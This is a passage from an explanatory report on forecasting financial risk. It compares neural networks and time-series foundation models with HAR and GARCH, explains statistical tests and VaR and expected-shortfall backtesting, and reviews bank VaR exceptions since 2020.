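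Brini also estimated what the lead would be worth to an investor who adjusts a position every day to keep its volatility constant. Before trading costs, the lead was worth about two basis points of wealth a year, or $20,000 on $100 million. A perfect forecast would have been worth 46 basis points more than Log-HAR. After subtracting bid-ask spreads, the gain from Tiny Time Mixers rose to 21 basis points, mainly because its forecasts changed less from day to day and so required less trading.

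Two of Brini's findings conflict with earlier work. Researchers who tested TimesFM on stock indices had concluded that it needed fine-tuning to compete with HAR, but when Brini fine-tuned Tiny Time Mixers and Sundial on the volatility of US stocks up to 2021, their accuracy from 2022 to 2026 did not improve consistently. Brini's conventional networks also did much worse than those of Christensen and colleagues. On the same measure, the squared error of one-day-ahead variance forecasts, Brini's networks were 15% to 23% less accurate than Log-HAR. Neither a shorter training sample nor earlier stopping accounts for the gap. The two sets of networks also differed in assets, years and training target, so it remains unclear when a network trained on a single asset beats HAR.

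To check whether leakage during pretraining had helped the foundation models, Brini compared each model's accuracy before and after its makers last changed its weights, using models without pretraining as a control. Accuracy did not deteriorate significantly in any of the 27 comparisons. The check is weak for the newest models, since only 83 trading days followed the last change to TimesFM 2.5.

### Telling a better model from a lucky one

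A difference in average loss may be chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual check, starts from the daily difference between two models' losses:

dₜ = loss of model A − loss of model B

DM = average of dₜ / standard error of that average

If the models are equally accurate, DM lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Suppose model B's average QLIKE is 0.010 lower over 1,000 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√1,000, or 0.0063, so DM is 1.6 and the advantage could easily be luck. When forecasts cover several days, neighbouring differences overlap and are correlated. The test will exaggerate the evidence unless the standard error allows for this correlation.

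An analyst comparing many models can compute a model confidence set. The analyst first tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the analyst removes a poor performer and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. The remaining models are those the analyst cannot distinguish from the best using the available data.

A developer who reports that a network "belongs to the set of best models" has shown only that the data do not rule it out. In Brini's one-day comparison, Tiny Time Mixers was in the set for every asset, and Log-HAR was in it for 94% of them. A version of HAR with an extra term for price jumps was in the set for 92%, although its loss was on average 18% higher than Log-HAR's. It was significantly worse than Log-HAR on only 11 of the 50 assets by a Diebold–Mariano test. Daily losses on a single asset are noisy, so a wide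 set often means that the test had little power.

Trying many models creates the opposite problem. If a developer tests 20 designs that are no better than HAR, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing significantly better, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Reporting only the winner makes the result look far stronger than it is. Developers can avoid this by choosing the design on validation data, using the test period once and recording every design tried. Similarly, Brini set a common length of history for the foundation models in advance. The best length varied by model and horizon, but choosing it on the test data would have biased the comparison. Statistical corrections for multiple testing also help. In Brini's study, they reduced the number of significant wins for every model but left the ranking almost unchanged.

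The random seed is another source of luck, as Ye and Borde's collapsed runs showed. A fair report therefore gives the average and spread of results over many seeds. If the bank will average the forecasts of several networks, the developer should test that average.

A fair comparison requires as much effort on the baseline as on the network. HAR has few settings to tune, but the developer still has to choose its scale, estimation window and estimation method, and how often to refit it. If the developer searches over hundreds of network designs but uses the first HAR model that runs, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort.

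### Gains in the tail

A better volatility forecast should improve VaR, but a study long enough to detect the better forecast may be too short to detect the better VaR. Suppose returns on the example book are normal with a volatility of 1%, and a model's 99% VaR is always 10% too low, at $2.09 million instead of $2.33 million. The average pinball loss is then only about 3% higher than with the correct VaR. Nearly all the information comes from the few days with large losses, so a Diebold–Mariano test would need about 3,400 trading days, or more than 13 years, to have an even chance of showing that the model is worse than a correct one. A test that scores the underlying volatility forecast by QLIKE would need only about 170 days for the same chance of detecting the 10% error, assuming that realised variance is about as unpredictable as Brini's losses imply.

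Christensen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Machine learning also led in their VaR application, but by smaller margins that were less often significant. In Kılıç's VaR comparison, which used filtered historical simulation, the HAR model with a gradual transition did best.

For foundation models, the main evidence on VaR is Goel and colleagues' 2024 test of an early version of TimesFM. It covers a global index of 100 large companies and 91 of its members from January 2015 to September 2023. Over those 2,268 days, a correct 99% VaR should produce about 23 exceptions per series. Goel and colleagues divided the actual number of exceptions by the expected number and measured how far the ratio was from 1. On average, the ratio for the fine-tuned model designed for one-day forecasts was 0.56 closer to 1 than the ratio for GARCH with normal errors, a difference of about 13 exceptions. It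 was only 0.10 closer, or about two exceptions, than the ratio for a generalised autoregressive score (GAS) model, which adjusts VaR directly in response to exceptions. The fine-tuned model and GAS had about the same pinball loss.

The standard models were again at a disadvantage, because Goel and colleagues estimated the GARCH and GAS parameters on data from 2005 to 2014 and kept them fixed for the whole test. Historical simulation was the only standard method whose estimation window moved forward every day. TimesFM beat historical simulation significantly at the 97.5%, 95% and 90% levels, but at the 99% level its advantage was 0.02, or half an exception per series, which was not significant. However, the significance tests compare averages across stocks as if the stocks were independent, when they tend to have their exceptions on the same days.

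A more recent comparison seems to show a large advantage for an LSTM. In *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance*, Al Mamun, Devnath and colleagues (2025) tested a 95% VaR for the S&P 500 over 1,257 days from January 2020 to December 2024. A correct model should have about 63 exceptions, with a standard deviation of 8.

| Model | Exceptions | Share of days |
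|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68 | 5.4% |
| Dynamic linear model | 75 | 6.0% |
| GARCH(1,1), Student-t errors | 130 | 10.3% |

The dynamic linear model assumes that an underlying level drifts over time, and it updates its estimate of that level every day. Its count and the LSTM's are both within two standard deviations of 63, so the gap between them is weak evidence that the LSTM is better. GARCH is the outlier, with exceptions on 10.3% of days. If returns are normally distributed, that rate means its VaR is typically about 23% too low. For the example book, that would be a 95% VaR of $1.26 million instead of $1.64 million.

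GARCH's variance forecast rises after every large loss, so it should not remain far too low for five years unless something is wrong with the set-up. In Goel and colleagues' test, GARCH with Student-t errors had a ratio of actual to expected exceptions at the 95% level that was on average only 0.11 further from 1 than TimesFM's, even with GARCH's parameters fixed since 2014. Here GARCH's ratio is 2.07. A simple scaling mistake could produce such a rate. A Student-t variable with four degrees of freedom has a variance of 2, so a programmer has to multiply its quantile by 0.71 before applying it to a volatility forecast. Multiplying by 0.71 twice would produce exceptions on 10.3% of days, compared with the expected 5%.

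That explanation is a guess, but other figures in the paper also point to errors. The mean absolute error and the root mean squared error of the GARCH volatility forecasts are both 0.0684, which is possible only if every error is the same size. The exception rate for the dynamic linear model is about 4.8% in the text but 6.0% in the results table. Al Mamun and colleagues also describe two different training periods. The 130 exceptions are therefore better evidence of a badly specified baseline than of a weak method. The LSTM's good total over five years may not mean that its forecast rose and fell with risk either, because its VaR combines a forecast of the mean with resampled past errors.

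Another form of machine learning did no better than the standard models. Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025), in *Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, used three dynamic Bayesian networks to predict returns on the S&P 500, and added the predictions to the historical returns from which they calculated a ten-day 99% VaR. These networks are not deep-learning models but graphs of probabilistic links between variables, both on the same day and from one day to the next. From 1991 to 2020, autoregressive models (the family that includes GARCH) were the most accurate, and the Bayesian networks only matched historical simulation, despite the added predictions. Small differences between the models are weak evidence, because thirty years contain only about 750 separate ten-day periods, in which a correct 99% VaR would have seven or eight exceptions. When VaR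 was calibrated to a period of market stress, losses exceeded the forecasts so rarely that the test could hardly distinguish between the models.

### What banks use

Historical simulation remains the usual choice at banks. In the EBA's 2025 benchmarking exercise, 67% of EU banks used it. Gross and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Pérignon and Smith that also found it to be the most common method among international banks. Their review suggests that banks choose it partly because it is easy to implement, needs little computing power and tends to pass regulatory backtests, even though its exceptions cluster and its forecasts contain little information about future volatility.

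Banks also have an incentive to report a lower VaR, because it usually reduces their required capital. Gross and colleagues cite research by McAleer and da Veiga, which found that banks can gain from a model that understates risk if the penalty for extra exceptions costs less than the capital saved. A more accurate network would not necessarily be more profitable for a bank in that position. Other research in their review found that banks' VaR was too high in ordinary times. Greater accuracy could reduce required capital at those banks, but they would first have to convince a supervisor.

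There is much less evidence on machine learning itself. In the EBA's exercise, a third of banks did not use historical simulation, so at most a third could have replaced it with a neural network in their capital models. The actual share is probably far smaller, since that third must also include banks that use other conventional methods. A bank can also use a network to set internal trading limits, or run one as a challenger to its official model, and neither use would necessarily appear in a supervisor's comparison of capital models.

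## Backtesting: counting the days on which losses exceed the forecast

A backtest checks a single model against its own stated probability, whereas the tests in the previous section compare one model with another. Losses should exceed a bank's 99% VaR on about 1% of days, and one such exception should not make another more likely the next day.

### Running the backtest

The bank calculates tomorrow's VaR from the data available at today's close and stores the figure before trading begins. An old forecast recalculated later with a retrained network does not count in the backtest, because the network's weights already reflect what happened.

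A day later, the bank calculates its actual profit and loss, which includes any trading during the day, and its hypothetical profit and loss, which it gets by revaluing the previous evening's positions at the new closing prices. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to use both and to exclude fees and commissions from each. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that VaR describes a fixed set of positions, so trading during the day can cause an exception even when the model is sound, and steady fee income can hide exceptions that would reveal a faulty model.

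Suppose the example book has a VaR of $2.33 million. The positions it held overnight would have lost $2.6 million, but the traders sell early and lose only $2.1 million. That day is an exception on the hypothetical measure alone. The bank keeps a separate count for each measure and reports the larger, so three hypothetical exceptions and three actual ones count as three, even if they fall on six different days. A day on which the bank cannot produce a VaR or a result also counts as an exception. (A separate check, the profit-and-loss attribution test, examines whether the risk model values the positions correctly.)

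### Kupiec's test of the count

The example book should average 2.5 exceptions per year of 250 trading days. Suppose it has nine in one year. *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995) gives the usual test of whether that is too many.

If exceptions are independent and each day has the same probability p of one, the probability of a particular sequence with x exceptions in T days is

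L(p) = pˣ × (1 − p)ᵀ⁻ˣ

The value of p that makes the observed sequence most likely is the observed share, x/T. Kupiec's statistic compares the likelihood at that value with the likelihood at the value the bank claims. It is twice the logarithm of their ratio:

LR(count) = 2 × [x × ln((x/T)/p) + (T − x) × ln((1 − x/T)/(1 − p))]

With nine exceptions, x/T is 3.6%, and the statistic is

2 × [9 × ln(0.036/0.01) + 241 × ln(0.964/0.99)] = 2 × (11.53 − 6.41) = 10.2

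If the model is correct and the sample is long, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The statistic here is 10.2, so the bank should reject the model. The model would have passed with six exceptions (3.56) but not with seven (5.50).

The test also rejects a model with too few exceptions. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) points out that the formula breaks down at zero exceptions because it contains the logarithm of zero. The usual fix is to set the term containing it to zero, which gives a statistic of 5.03, high enough to reject the model. But a correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%. The test rejects it in both cases, or 9.5% of years, almost twice the intended rate.

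### Christoffersen's tests of the timing

Kupiec's statistic is the same whether the nine exceptions fall in nine different months or on nine consecutive days. Christoffersen (1998) argued in *Evaluating interval forecasts* that a correct count is not enough when volatility changes over time. A model that adapts too slowly can produce the right number of exceptions on average but have most of them in turbulent weeks, when the bank is least able to absorb the losses.

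Christoffersen's independence test sorts each pair of consecutive days into four groups. Let n₀₁ be the number of times an exception follows a day without one, n₁₁ the number of times an exception follows another exception, and n₀₀ and n₁₀ the corresponding numbers for days without an exception. The exception rates after the two kinds of day are

π₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) and π₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁)

If exceptions are independent, both rates should be close to the overall rate π. The test compares the likelihood using two separate rates with the likelihood using one. In the form given by *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022), with the logarithm written out, the statistic is

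LR(timing) = 2 × [n₀₀ ln(1 − π₀) + n₀₁ ln π₀ + n₁₀ ln(1 − π₁) + n₁₁ ln π₁ − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) ln(1 − π) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) ln π]

Its critical value is also 3.84. The conditional-coverage test adds the count and timing statistics and compares the sum with 5.99, the 5% critical value for two degrees of freedom.

If the nine exceptions are scattered so that no two fall on consecutive days, n₀₁ is 9, n₁₁ is 0, π₀ is 3.75% and π₁ is zero. If all nine fall on consecutive days, n₀₁ is 1 and n₁₁ is 8, so the exception rate is 0.4% after an ordinary day (π₀) and 89% after an exception (π₁). The table gives results for these two patterns and two others, all over 250 days.

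| Pattern of exceptions | Count (critical value 3.84) | Timing (3.84) | Joint (5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, scattered | 10.2 | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| Nine in a row | 10.2 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
| Nine, on every second day | 10.2 | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| Four in a row | 0.8 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Four exceptions in a row pass Kupiec's test easily but fail the timing test. In the third row, nine exceptions in 17 trading days are clearly a cluster, but no two are on consecutive days, so the timing test gives the same statistic as it would for scattered exceptions. Campbell notes that an independence test detects only the kind of dependence its designer specified. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, therefore proposed tests based on the number of days between exceptions. In one of their settings, which Campbell cites, such a test detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with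 28% for the test based on consecutive days.

In the S&P 500 comparison by Al Mamun and colleagues, some models passed one test and failed another. The LSTM passed all three. The dynamic linear model passed the count test with a statistic of 2.3 but failed the timing test with 4.1 and the joint test with 6.5. One passage describes this model's exceptions as free of clustering, which contradicts the rest of the paper. GARCH failed the count test with 58.5 but passed the timing test with 1.8. A constant scaling mistake, suggested above as the explanation for GARCH's poor result, would produce too many exceptions without significant clustering.

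### The Basel zones

Supervisors use a simpler rule. The Basel Committee places a bank in the green zone if it has up to four exceptions in 250 days, the amber zone (formerly yellow) if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. A bank outside the green zone generally faces a higher capital requirement.

The error rates of this rule follow from the binomial distribution. If exceptions are independent and have probability p, the probability of exactly k in 250 days is

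Pr(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, the probabilities for zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance of five or more. The table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee's guidance. Its second column gives the figure that the example book would report as its 99% VaR at each level of true coverage, if returns are normal.

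| True coverage | Reported VaR | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | $2.33 million | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | $2.05 million | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | $1.88 million | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | $1.75 million | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | $1.64 million | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it stays in the green zone in 44% of years. If the zone ended at two exceptions, that figure would fall to 12%, but a correct model would leave the zone in 46% of years. The Committee concluded that no single threshold makes both errors rare, so it added a middle zone in which the supervisor should ask for more information before acting.

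The true error rates differ somewhat from those in the table. A correct model leaves the green zone more than 10.8% of the time if the bank reports the larger of two counts. Clustering also makes the yearly count more variable, so a model with the right long-run average can have several green years followed by a red one. The zones don't depend on when exceptions occur, so the bank with four in a row would remain green.

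### How little one year can show

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a wrong model. Campbell reports a calculation by Kupiec for a bank that reports its 97% VaR as its 99% VaR. For the example book, that means reporting $1.88 million instead of $2.33 million. The count test has a 65% chance of detecting this in one year and about a 90% chance in two. Campbell gives the cut-off as eight exceptions, but the 65% figure corresponds to seven. With a cut-off of eight, the chance of detection in one year is about half.

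Clustering of exceptions is harder to detect. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) measures the power of Christoffersen's joint test by simulating exceptions over 572 days. In one setting for a 99% VaR, the probability of an exception was about 21% after another exception and 0.8% after an ordinary day. The test failed to detect this clustering in 57% of samples. With a 95% VaR and the same gap between the two probabilities, the failure rate was only 16%, because there were five times as many exceptions.

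The results are worse still for historical simulation, the method most banks use. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, fitted GARCH models to the profits and losses of four trading desks at a large bank, simulated new profits and losses from those models, and calculated a 99% VaR by historical simulation. They set each test to reject a correct model 10% of the time. Over 250 days, Kupiec's test rejected historical simulation in 7% to 21% of samples, depending on the desk. Over 1,500 days, it rejected only 0.5% to 11%. A longer sample made detection less likely because historical simulation gets the average number of exceptions roughly right. Kupiec's test only counts exceptions, so it cannot detect that the VaR is too low in turbulent markets and too high in calm ones.

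The best test in their comparison, the CAViaR test, rejected historical simulation in 33% to 47% of samples at 250 days and 62% to 74% at 1,500. It uses a regression to check whether yesterday's exception or the VaR forecast helps to predict today's exception. An extreme example shows why the test includes the forecast. Suppose a model reports a VaR of $10 million for the example book on 98% of days and zero on the remaining 2%, which it picks at random. Losses practically never exceed $10 million, and the book loses money on about half of the days with zero VaR. Exceptions therefore occur at random on about 1% of days, and the model should pass Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests as often as a correct one. The CAViaR test can detect the fault because the exceptions occur when VaR is zero. The networks that collapsed in Ye and Borde's experiments had a milder form of this fault, with some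 variance forecasts close to zero.

Berkowitz and colleagues also tested the desks' actual VaR figures. One desk had a single exception in 623 days, when about six were expected, and failed Kupiec's test because its VaR was too high. Another had four exceptions against an expected six and passed Kupiec's test, but a test for dependence over five days rejected its model. A third passed every test that used only its own data but failed when Berkowitz and colleagues added the other desks' VaR forecasts to the CAViaR regression. The bank therefore already had information that could have improved that desk's forecast.

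Samples this small also make the standard critical values unreliable. One test based on the time between exceptions rejected 53% of correct 99% VaR models with 250 days of data, when it should have rejected 10%. Berkowitz and colleagues solved this by simulating thousands of exception records from a correct model and comparing the test statistic from the actual record with those from the simulated ones. The method takes little computation and also works for Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests.

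### Backtesting expected shortfall

Kupiec's test needs no assumption about the distribution of returns because an exception is a yes-or-no event with a known probability. ES has no such event, so a bank has to examine how large the losses beyond VaR were, which depends on a handful of days and on the shape of the tail. A bank can still check whether one model's ES forecasts agree with the losses that followed, and *Back-testing expected shortfall* (Acerbi and Székely, 2014) proposes three ways to do so. The paper also describes how the discovery that ES is not elicitable led people to believe that it could not be backtested, but elicitability concerns the scoring of competing forecasts.

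One of them, the unconditional test, starts from the definition of ES. Let α be the tail probability, here 2.5%, and let Iₜ be 1 on days when the loss Lₜ exceeds the 97.5% VaR and 0 on other days. For a continuous distribution, the expected value of Lₜ × Iₜ is α × ESₜ. The statistic compares the two over T days:

Z = 1 − 1/(T × α) × the sum of Lₜ × Iₜ / ESₜ

A correct model gives an average Z of zero, and a negative Z means tail losses were more frequent or larger than the model implied. If returns are normal, a correct model produces a Z below about −0.7 in 5% of years.

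The example book has a 97.5% VaR of $1.96 million and an ES of $2.34 million, and T × α, the expected number of exceptions in a year, is 6.25. Suppose six losses in a year exceed VaR and average $2.34 million. Then Z is 1 − 6/6.25 = 0.04, and the model passes. Suppose instead that four of the six losses are $2.1 million and two are $9.5 million. They total $27.4 million, so Z is 1 − 27.4/(6.25 × 2.34) = −0.87, and the model fails. Counting exceptions would not reveal this problem, because there are six at the 97.5% level, almost exactly the expected number, and only two at the 99% level.

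However, the test's result can depend on a single day. If one of the two $9.5 million losses had been $2.1 million instead, Z would have been −0.37 and the model would have passed. Small errors in the tail are also hard to detect. If returns follow the Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom from the first section but the bank assumes they are normal, its ES is about a seventh too low, yet the model would fail this test in only about 15% of years.

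The result also depends on the VaR forecast, because the sum includes only days on which the loss exceeds VaR. In later work, Acerbi and Székely develop ES tests in which the VaR forecast has little influence and the direction of the bias it causes is known. MathWorks' *Overview of Expected Shortfall Backtesting* documents a conditional version, in which the model has to pass a VaR backtest and then a separate test of ES.

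Another approach is to count exceptions at several VaR levels, since ES is an average of VaR over the tail. Kratz, Lok and McNeil, in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, found that this requires at least four levels. Using more than one level also helps to test VaR itself. Campbell simulated a year of returns for a bank whose VaR was always 10% too low. Kupiec's test at the 99% level detected the error 19% of the time, while a test that also used the 95% and 90% levels detected it 36% of the time. However, a model with an accurate tail may fail a test at several levels because it describes ordinary losses badly. A bank also cannot apply such a test to a network that forecasts only the 1% quantile, which is a reason for developers to forecast several quantiles or the whole distribution.

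### Errors that cancel out

A backtest of the whole book can pass because errors on different positions offset one another. Suppose the example book consists of two desks with independent, normally distributed results. The first has a daily volatility of $0.8 million and the second $0.6 million, so the book's volatility is √(0.64 + 0.36), or $1 million. If the model swaps the two desks' figures, its VaR for the whole book is still $2.33 million, and exceptions still occur on 1% of days.

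At the first desk, however, the model's VaR is $1.40 million when the correct figure is $1.86 million. The desk has about ten exceptions a year instead of 2.5. The bank is unlikely to notice them in the total, because on many of those days the second desk makes money or loses little. If the bank closes the second desk, the bank's VaR immediately becomes 25% too low, although nobody has changed the model.

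The Basel Committee therefore also requires backtests for each trading desk, but the limits are generous. A desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in 12 months. The first desk's true coverage is about 96%, and by the Committee's probabilities, a desk with that coverage has about an 80% chance of staying within the 12-exception limit. A bank that wants to find such errors needs tighter limits of its own, or backtests on hypothetical portfolios that isolate particular risks.

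### Choosing the model that passes

A backtest is only fair if the developer has not used its results to choose the model. Suppose a developer has five models, each with a true coverage of 98% and therefore a 44% chance of being green. If their exceptions are independent, the chance that at least one is green is 1 − 0.561⁵, or 94%. With ten such independent models whose true coverage is only 97%, the chance is 75%. In practice, models tested on the same days tend to have exceptions together, which lowers these figures, but trying more versions raises them. Selection does not improve the next year's forecasts, so a 98% model that passed still has only a 44% chance of being green in the following year.

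A team can tune a model to the test period without intending to cheat. It might see seven exceptions, look for the cause, add an input, retrain and find four. Each step looks like ordinary model improvement, but the team has now used the test period for development. The choice of what to measure can have the same effect. Al Mamun and colleagues compared their volatility models using 94% prediction intervals, a level they had calibrated to give the best results for their own dynamic linear model. The LSTM still came closer to the target, with intervals that contained 94.7% of outcomes, compared with 97.4% for the dynamic linear model.

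Selection is more dangerous with a flexible network because a developer can produce many candidates whose forecasts can differ considerably. The developer can vary the inputs, the layers, the loss function, the stopping point and the random seed, and changing the seed alone produces as many candidates as there is time to train. In historical simulation, the developer can vary the length of the window and the weights on past days, but most versions will have exceptions on much the same dates.

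A network can also fit the particular days that caused the exceptions. Suppose the example book has nine exceptions, all with losses below $3 million. Raising VaR to $3 million on five of those days would move the bank from amber to green and raise average VaR over the year by only about $13,000. A GARCH model, with three parameters, can hardly make such a selective change. A network with hundreds of weights may find a combination of inputs that occurred on those five days and few others. The combination may be a coincidence, in which case it will not help forecast the next large loss.

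Training on the pinball loss makes the problem more direct, because that loss favours forecasts with the right share of exceptions. A network fully trained on a period will have close to the right number of exceptions in that period, however poor its forecasts are for other periods, so it will almost automatically pass Kupiec's test on the training data. Even if the developer uses the test year only to decide when to stop training, the count for that year is no longer independent evidence.

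The cleanest evidence comes from forecasts that the bank made with an already fixed model and stored before the outcomes were known. Such evidence accumulates slowly. If the bank retrains its network every quarter, each set of weights is in use for about 63 trading days, in which a correct 99% VaR should produce 0.6 exceptions on average. The bank can pool the quarters, but the backtest then evaluates the whole retraining procedure and provides very little evidence about the weights in use today.

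## When markets change: why a model that passed its backtest fails

A backtest shows how a model performed in the markets of the test period, so a backtest on a year of calm trading reveals little about how the model will perform in a crisis. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a model receives in use differ systematically from its training data. The inputs may take values that were rare or absent in training. The relationship between inputs and outcomes may also change, so that the same recent returns precede larger losses than before. A regime change in the market often involves both.

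### How quickly VaR catches up

Suppose the example book had two exceptions in the past year, with a volatility of 1% and a VaR of $2.33 million. Volatility then triples to 3% and the forecast does not move. A loss of $2.33 million is now only 0.78 standard deviations, so

Pr(exception) = Φ(−2.326/3) = 21.9%

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The bank should expect 4.4 exceptions in the next 20 trading days instead of 0.2. There is a 45% chance of five or more, which would take the bank out of the green zone whatever happened in the rest of the year.

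The correct VaR is now $6.98 million. Historical simulation approaches it slowly. After 20 days, its 250-day window contains 20 turbulent days and 230 calm ones, and its VaR is roughly the loss exceeded on 2.5 of those 250 days. GARCH adjusts faster. With the parameters used earlier, its next variance is on average 0.02 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.90 × the current one, so each day it closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 7.4. It settles there, below the true variance of 9, because its parameters still imply a long-run volatility of 1%.

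| Method | VaR after 5 days | After 20 days | After 60 days | Expected exceptions in the first 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged forecast | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | 4.4 |
| Historical simulation, 250 days | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $5.2 million | about 3.5 |
| GARCH, fixed parameters | $4.4 million | $6.0 million | $6.3 million | about 1.5 |
| Correct VaR | $7.0 million | $7.0 million | $7.0 million | 0.2 |

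A neural network's weights stay fixed until the bank retrains it, but its forecast changes whenever its inputs do. If one input is the volatility of the last five days, that input reaches about 3% within a week. How the forecast responds depends on the network's training. In calm years, most jumps in five-day volatility fade quickly, so a network trained on those years learns to forecast a fall back towards the average, and its forecast will be too low if the turbulence persists.

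None of these methods helps on the first day of turbulence, when a model that uses only past prices has the same 22% chance of an exception as a model that never changes. Option prices can give some warning, but only if traders expect the turbulence.

### Inputs outside the training range

Developers usually rescale each input by its average and standard deviation in the training data. If five-day volatility averaged 1% in training, with a standard deviation of 0.3%, a reading of 3% enters the network as 6.7. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data, and there were no data near 6.7, so the forecast there depends mostly on the mathematical form of the network.

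An LSTM's output, h, lies between −1 and 1 because it is the product of a sigmoid and a tanh, so any VaR that ordinary layers calculate from it has a ceiling. If the last layer computes VaR as 2.5 + 1.5h, in millions of dollars, VaR can never exceed $4 million, however volatile the market becomes. With volatility at 3%, losses would exceed that ceiling on 9% of days.

Decision trees level off too, because a tree gives the same forecast for every input beyond its last dividing point. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) tested a 99% VaR from boosted trees on a broad US stock index from January 2018 to December 2024. Losses exceeded it on 4.05% of days, compared with 1.94% for GARCH and 1.83% for historical simulation, even though Schmitt refitted the trees every 21 days. A ceiling on the forecast could explain this result, but the test does not isolate the cause.

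Multilayer perceptrons often use functions that become straight lines for large inputs, so the forecast can keep rising or falling without limit as inputs grow. A few extreme training days and the random starting weights determine the slope. This may explain why networks became so unstable when Ye and Borde gave them recent market volatility as a direct input. The networks' forecast error rose substantially during the COVID-19 crash, and 28 of 30 training runs collapsed when Ye and Borde repeated the experiment on 1,552 Japanese stocks.

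One partial remedy is to divide each window of returns by its own standard deviation, then multiply the forecast by the same number. Wood and colleagues do this in all their networks. If every return in the window triples, the inputs stay the same and the forecast triples. But the rescaling adjusts slowly when volatility jumps. A 250-day window with 20 days at 3% and the rest at 1% has a standard deviation of only 1.28%, so the network still has to detect the recent spike.

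### Exceptions at banks since 2020

US banks publish their exceptions every quarter. The table combines exception counts from two Risk.net articles, *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* and *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter, US banks |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | 7 or fewer |
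| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Second quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2024 | fewer than 10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

If the roughly three dozen US banks that use internal models all had correct 99% VaR models, they would together have about 23 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. By that standard, VaR was too high in most quiet quarters. It was too low in the spring of 2025, when there were about one and a half times as many exceptions as expected, and in early 2020, when there were nine times as many. The average number of exceptions over several years could look reasonable even though VaR was wrong in nearly every quarter.

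Federal Reserve staff used confidential bank data to count 57 exceptions at nine systemically important banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each (*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Bank of America had seven, according to Risk.net's *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*. Losses on the 57 occasions came to $6.3 billion. Credit and interest-rate positions contributed most, but no single market explained the exceptions.

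Abboud and colleagues tested whether better models would have avoided the exceptions by applying simple models to an equal mix of US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. A GARCH model with data and parameters updated daily had six exceptions in the quarter. With parameters frozen in 2019 it had nine, the same as historical simulation, and when its data was also a week old it had 11. The link between recent moves and later volatility also seems to have changed. The estimated weight on the latest squared return rose from 0.29 before the crash to 0.39 after it, although both estimates are imprecise.

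Abboud and colleagues conclude that extraordinary markets, more than deficient models, caused the exceptions. US supervisors disregarded exceptions from most of March when setting capital. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that the simple alternatives would have failed too. Even the best of them had about ten times as many exceptions as a correct model should. The banks' average of 6.3 may also make their models look better than they were because, as Abboud and colleagues note, the cushion from setting VaR too high in normal times may have prevented some exceptions during the crash.

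Later episodes were milder. In the second quarter of 2025, after the US announced new tariffs in April, Goldman Sachs had two exceptions totalling $295 million in losses, JPMorgan Chase two totalling $188 million, and Morgan Stanley one of $87 million, Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports. JPMorgan's losses exceeded VaR by as much as 50%, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*. The two exceptions brought its total to six in nine months, and its capital multiplier rose to 3.5. In Europe, Risk.net's *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank each had two exceptions that month.

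VAR exceptions have risen again in 2026. Goldman Sachs had three in the first quarter, which pushed its multiplier above 3 for the first time in more than a decade (Walker, 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). Exceptions at US banks then more than doubled in a volatile third quarter (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

### How far models disagree in a crisis

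A bank that distrusts its own model in a crisis might check it against other models. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, measured how much the estimates from different models vary. They calculated daily 99% VaR by six common methods: historical simulation, a moving average of past variance, an exponentially weighted average, GARCH with normal errors, GARCH with Student-t errors, and extreme-value theory. They divided the highest figure by the lowest. If all six methods were equally good, the ratio should be close to 1.

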